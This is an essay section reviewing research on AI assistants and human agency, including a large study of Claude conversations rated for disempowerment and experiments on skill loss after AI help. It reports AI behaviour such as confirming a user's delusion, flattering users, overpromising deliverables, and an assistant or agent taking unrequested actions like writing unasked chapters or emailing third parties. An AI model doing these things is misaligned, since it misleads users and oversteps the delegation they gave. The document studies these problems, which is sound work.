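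Many people feel that relying on an assistant gives them more control over their lives. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. One participant learned enough about his son's autism to judge whether clinicians knew their subject. Another credited AI with speeding up her career and raising her pay. A business owner kept using her chatbot even after it repeatedly promised her an investor presentation, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting.

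These accounts suggest that dependence doesn't always feel like a loss. They are weaker evidence that people actually gained control, because Beacock and colleagues recorded perceptions and deliberately recruited heavy users. Some participants also had doubts. One man caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb." People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains, but they also used AI for more sensitive matters, so bad guidance could harm them more.

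### The case against

An assistant may know the subject well and still mistake the user's goal. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose AI advisers, points out that a general profile of someone's values may miss what matters in a particular task. An assistant that remembers the user's interest in public spending might reasonably but wrongly conclude that she wants a chapter on fares in her report. Writing that chapter would go beyond what she agreed to delegate.

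A user can delete a chapter she doesn't want, but other mistakes are harder to reverse. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), agents with more autonomy work longer without involving the user, and can affect files, accounts and other people in the meantime. If an agent has already emailed a bus company to ask about fares, the user can't take the message back.

Users may also stop forming goals of their own, because an assistant that always has a next step makes it unnecessary to think of one. Losing expertise alone does little harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS, which still leaves people free to choose where to go. Losing the habit of setting goals would be worse. It would also weaken consent, because a user with no plan of her own has nothing to compare the assistant's proposals with.

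Some evidence suggests that people readily take direction from an AI on personal matters. In an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Akbulut and colleagues, people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking with it for 20 minutes. Sharma and colleagues note that the experiment found no clear long-term benefit to well-being. That counts against assuming that the assistant knows best there, though following one piece of advice is a much smaller step than giving up one's own goals.

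The third and probably most serious objection is that users may not notice that the AI has taken the lead. People can't consent to or reverse a change they don't know about. Yun and colleagues' participants often noticed that Day was leading but misunderstood why. Giving users final approval doesn't solve the problem, because, as *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues, choosing whether to use an AI's output does not by itself give a person control over the action it carries out. A missing topic leaves no trace, whereas mistakes of expertise tend to leave something to check, such as a total that anyone can compare with the passenger figures.

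The last objection concerns the effect across many users. A consultant with a favorite subject influences a few clients, but a model that tends to suggest chapters on fares could influence everyone who asks it about buses. It is good for everyone to get the same answer when there is a right one, but when people's purposes differ, each user could be happy with her own report while night buses disappeared from reports all over the country. Users' consent can't settle this, because the loss falls partly on readers who never agreed to it, and no single user can reverse it. Maier and colleagues found less varied ideas in the model-led mode, but nobody seems to have measured whether real users' agendas are converging.

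### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of them at Anthropic, did the first large-scale analysis of how real conversations with an assistant may disempower people. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

An assistant can distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The assistant might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland, or her values by pressuring her into ranking economic needs above the environment. If she knows the facts and wants to protect the forest, her action is still distorted if she lets the assistant write a public comment that fails to express her view.

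Someone's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential," or whether a conversation could lead to such distortions. They analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. One model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe." The table combines the paper's figures with those in Anthropic's summary of it.

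| What is distorted | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Values | The user trusts only Claude's moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

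The last column also counts conversations with moderate potential, so its figure for actions is slightly higher than the rate of severe potential. The signs included regret from some people who had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote that "it wasn't me."

Severe cases were rare, but on a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would involve severe distortion of beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1 percent of those about software. This difference fits the distinction between expertise and values fairly well.

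In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. But it stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

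An assistant trained to earn high ratings might therefore learn to distort people's judgment. Sharma and colleagues tested the kind of model that scores replies during training, using 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change how common such answers were. So the model's scores didn't reflect the users' apparent preference, but using them to select replies did little to prevent disempowering answers.

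Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift toward personal subjects can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models, though the rise was too gradual for the release alone to explain it.

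The study is also limited to one company's assistant and examines each conversation separately, so it misses regret that a user never expressed to Claude. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Moderate distortion of beliefs was about five times as common as severe distortion, so if the model had wrongly rated one in 20 moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up about a quarter of the severe rate.

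The study also doesn't measure initiative. Users typically asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?" If a user asks whether her neighbors are spying on her and Claude says they are, she has kept the dialogue initiative under the 1990 rules because Claude answered her question, but her judgment may still be badly distorted. Users who kept asking Claude what to do were handing over the task initiative, but the ratings don't separate these cases from the others.

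The bus-report session is nearly the reverse, because the assistant took the lead without changing the user's views. It would probably have been rated "none," either because the first model removed it as routine work or because the second model detected nothing personal in it. It would count as distorted action only if the user cared about the night buses and submitted a report that left them out.

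### What researchers count as harm

Other researchers would judge the same afternoon differently because they define autonomy and agency differently. In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) found such differences throughout research on human–computer interaction. In a 2026 systematic review, Catena found them in philosophical and ethical writing on AI too. These differences make results easy to misread and hard to compare.

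| What the user should keep | Where the idea appears | Likely verdict on the bus-report session |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs, and judgments and actions that fit her values | Sharma and colleagues | Harmed only if the night buses mattered to her |
| A sense that she can shape her own life | Beacock and colleagues | Perhaps better off, with a longer report for less work |
| The ability to revise an earlier direction, and authority over what is carried out | *When History Overrides Intent* | Mostly unharmed, because she could have changed course |
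| The feeling that the work is her own | Maier and colleagues | Probably some loss |
| The lead in deciding what comes next | Research on initiative | Lost during the afternoon |

A user can therefore lose the initiative without any of the other losses. Not all such cases should count as harms, because many of them are sensible delegation.

### Working alone afterward

If people lose skills while an assistant leads, they may find it harder to take the lead back. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, asked whether people could lose skills without noticing. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes losing a skill from never developing it and from learning it wrongly by picking up an AI's mistakes.

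Several experiments have tested people immediately after taking the assistant away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants GPT-5 for a series of problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. All participants could skip problems without penalty.

| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI help and without it | Skipped, after AI help and without it |
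|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could pass that test by copying GPT-5's answers. The second experiment screened everyone before the help began and found a smaller gap in solving. Its difference in skipping could be due to chance.

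How people used the help seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but participants chose how to use GPT-5, so other differences between the groups may explain the result. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

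In *Borrowed or kept?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to different ways of using AI. One group had to write down their own position and an outline before the AI became available, then compare its points with theirs and write the final text. The researchers told another group to have the AI write an essay and to change as little as possible. A third group worked without AI. Everyone then wrote a second essay alone. In that essay, people who had adopted the AI's text reasoned somewhat worse than those who had worked without AI (*d* = −0.28), while those who had started from their own position did no worse than the group without AI.

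This experiment is the most relevant to initiative because one group had to commit to a direction before the AI could offer one. That group also wrote, compared and revised more, so we can't attribute the benefit only to keeping the lead. The second essay came only 15 to 20 minutes after the first, too soon to show a lasting loss of skill.

Other results are more encouraging. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that earlier AI use harmed people's answers once the AI was removed, and less-educated participants did slightly better. But the follow-up questions were about the task they had just finished, so they didn't test whether people could do a new one. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying scored higher on a later test, though the advantage faded. They were also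 more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores. The average benefit across 14 other studies was small, at 0.19 standard deviations.

Some of the apparent conflict between these findings arises because an assistant can either teach users or do the work for them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in high-school mathematics where unrestricted AI help lowered students' later scores, while a tutor designed to guide them largely avoided this harm. Some gains from practicing with AI last for weeks. In *AI-Mediated Informal Digital Learning of English for Speaking Development*, learners still spoke better than a conventionally taught group ten weeks later. In *From generative-AI feedback to sport skill learning*, an advantage remained after 14 days without the feedback.

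Evidence of lasting harm is thin. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real over about a month. Talking with an AI improved their accuracy by 21 percent on average. Accuracy on new items immediately after those conversations was 15.3 percent lower in the fourth week than at the start. But accuracy before each week's conversations didn't change significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of skill. The study also had no group without AI, so boredom or harder items could have caused the decline.

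The best-known evidence from real work concerns doctors in Poland who used AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills. Before the system arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Afterward, the rate was 22.4 percent. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients or the season may explain part of the drop. The system only pointed out possible growths while the doctors ran the examination, so skills could conceivably fade even when a person keeps most of the task initiative.

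These studies tested whether people could do assigned work alone. They don't show whether people regain the lead in deciding what work to do, because the researchers chose the problems, essay topics and news items. The nearest evidence is mixed. The student developers with a proactive chatbot used its suggestions less as their project went on. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with a flattering AI had a slightly weaker preference for advice from friends and family over AI than those who used a neutral one (*d* = 0.19), and the difference lasted throughout. To test this directly, researchers could have an assistant plan people's projects for several weeks, then ask those people to plan a new one alone.
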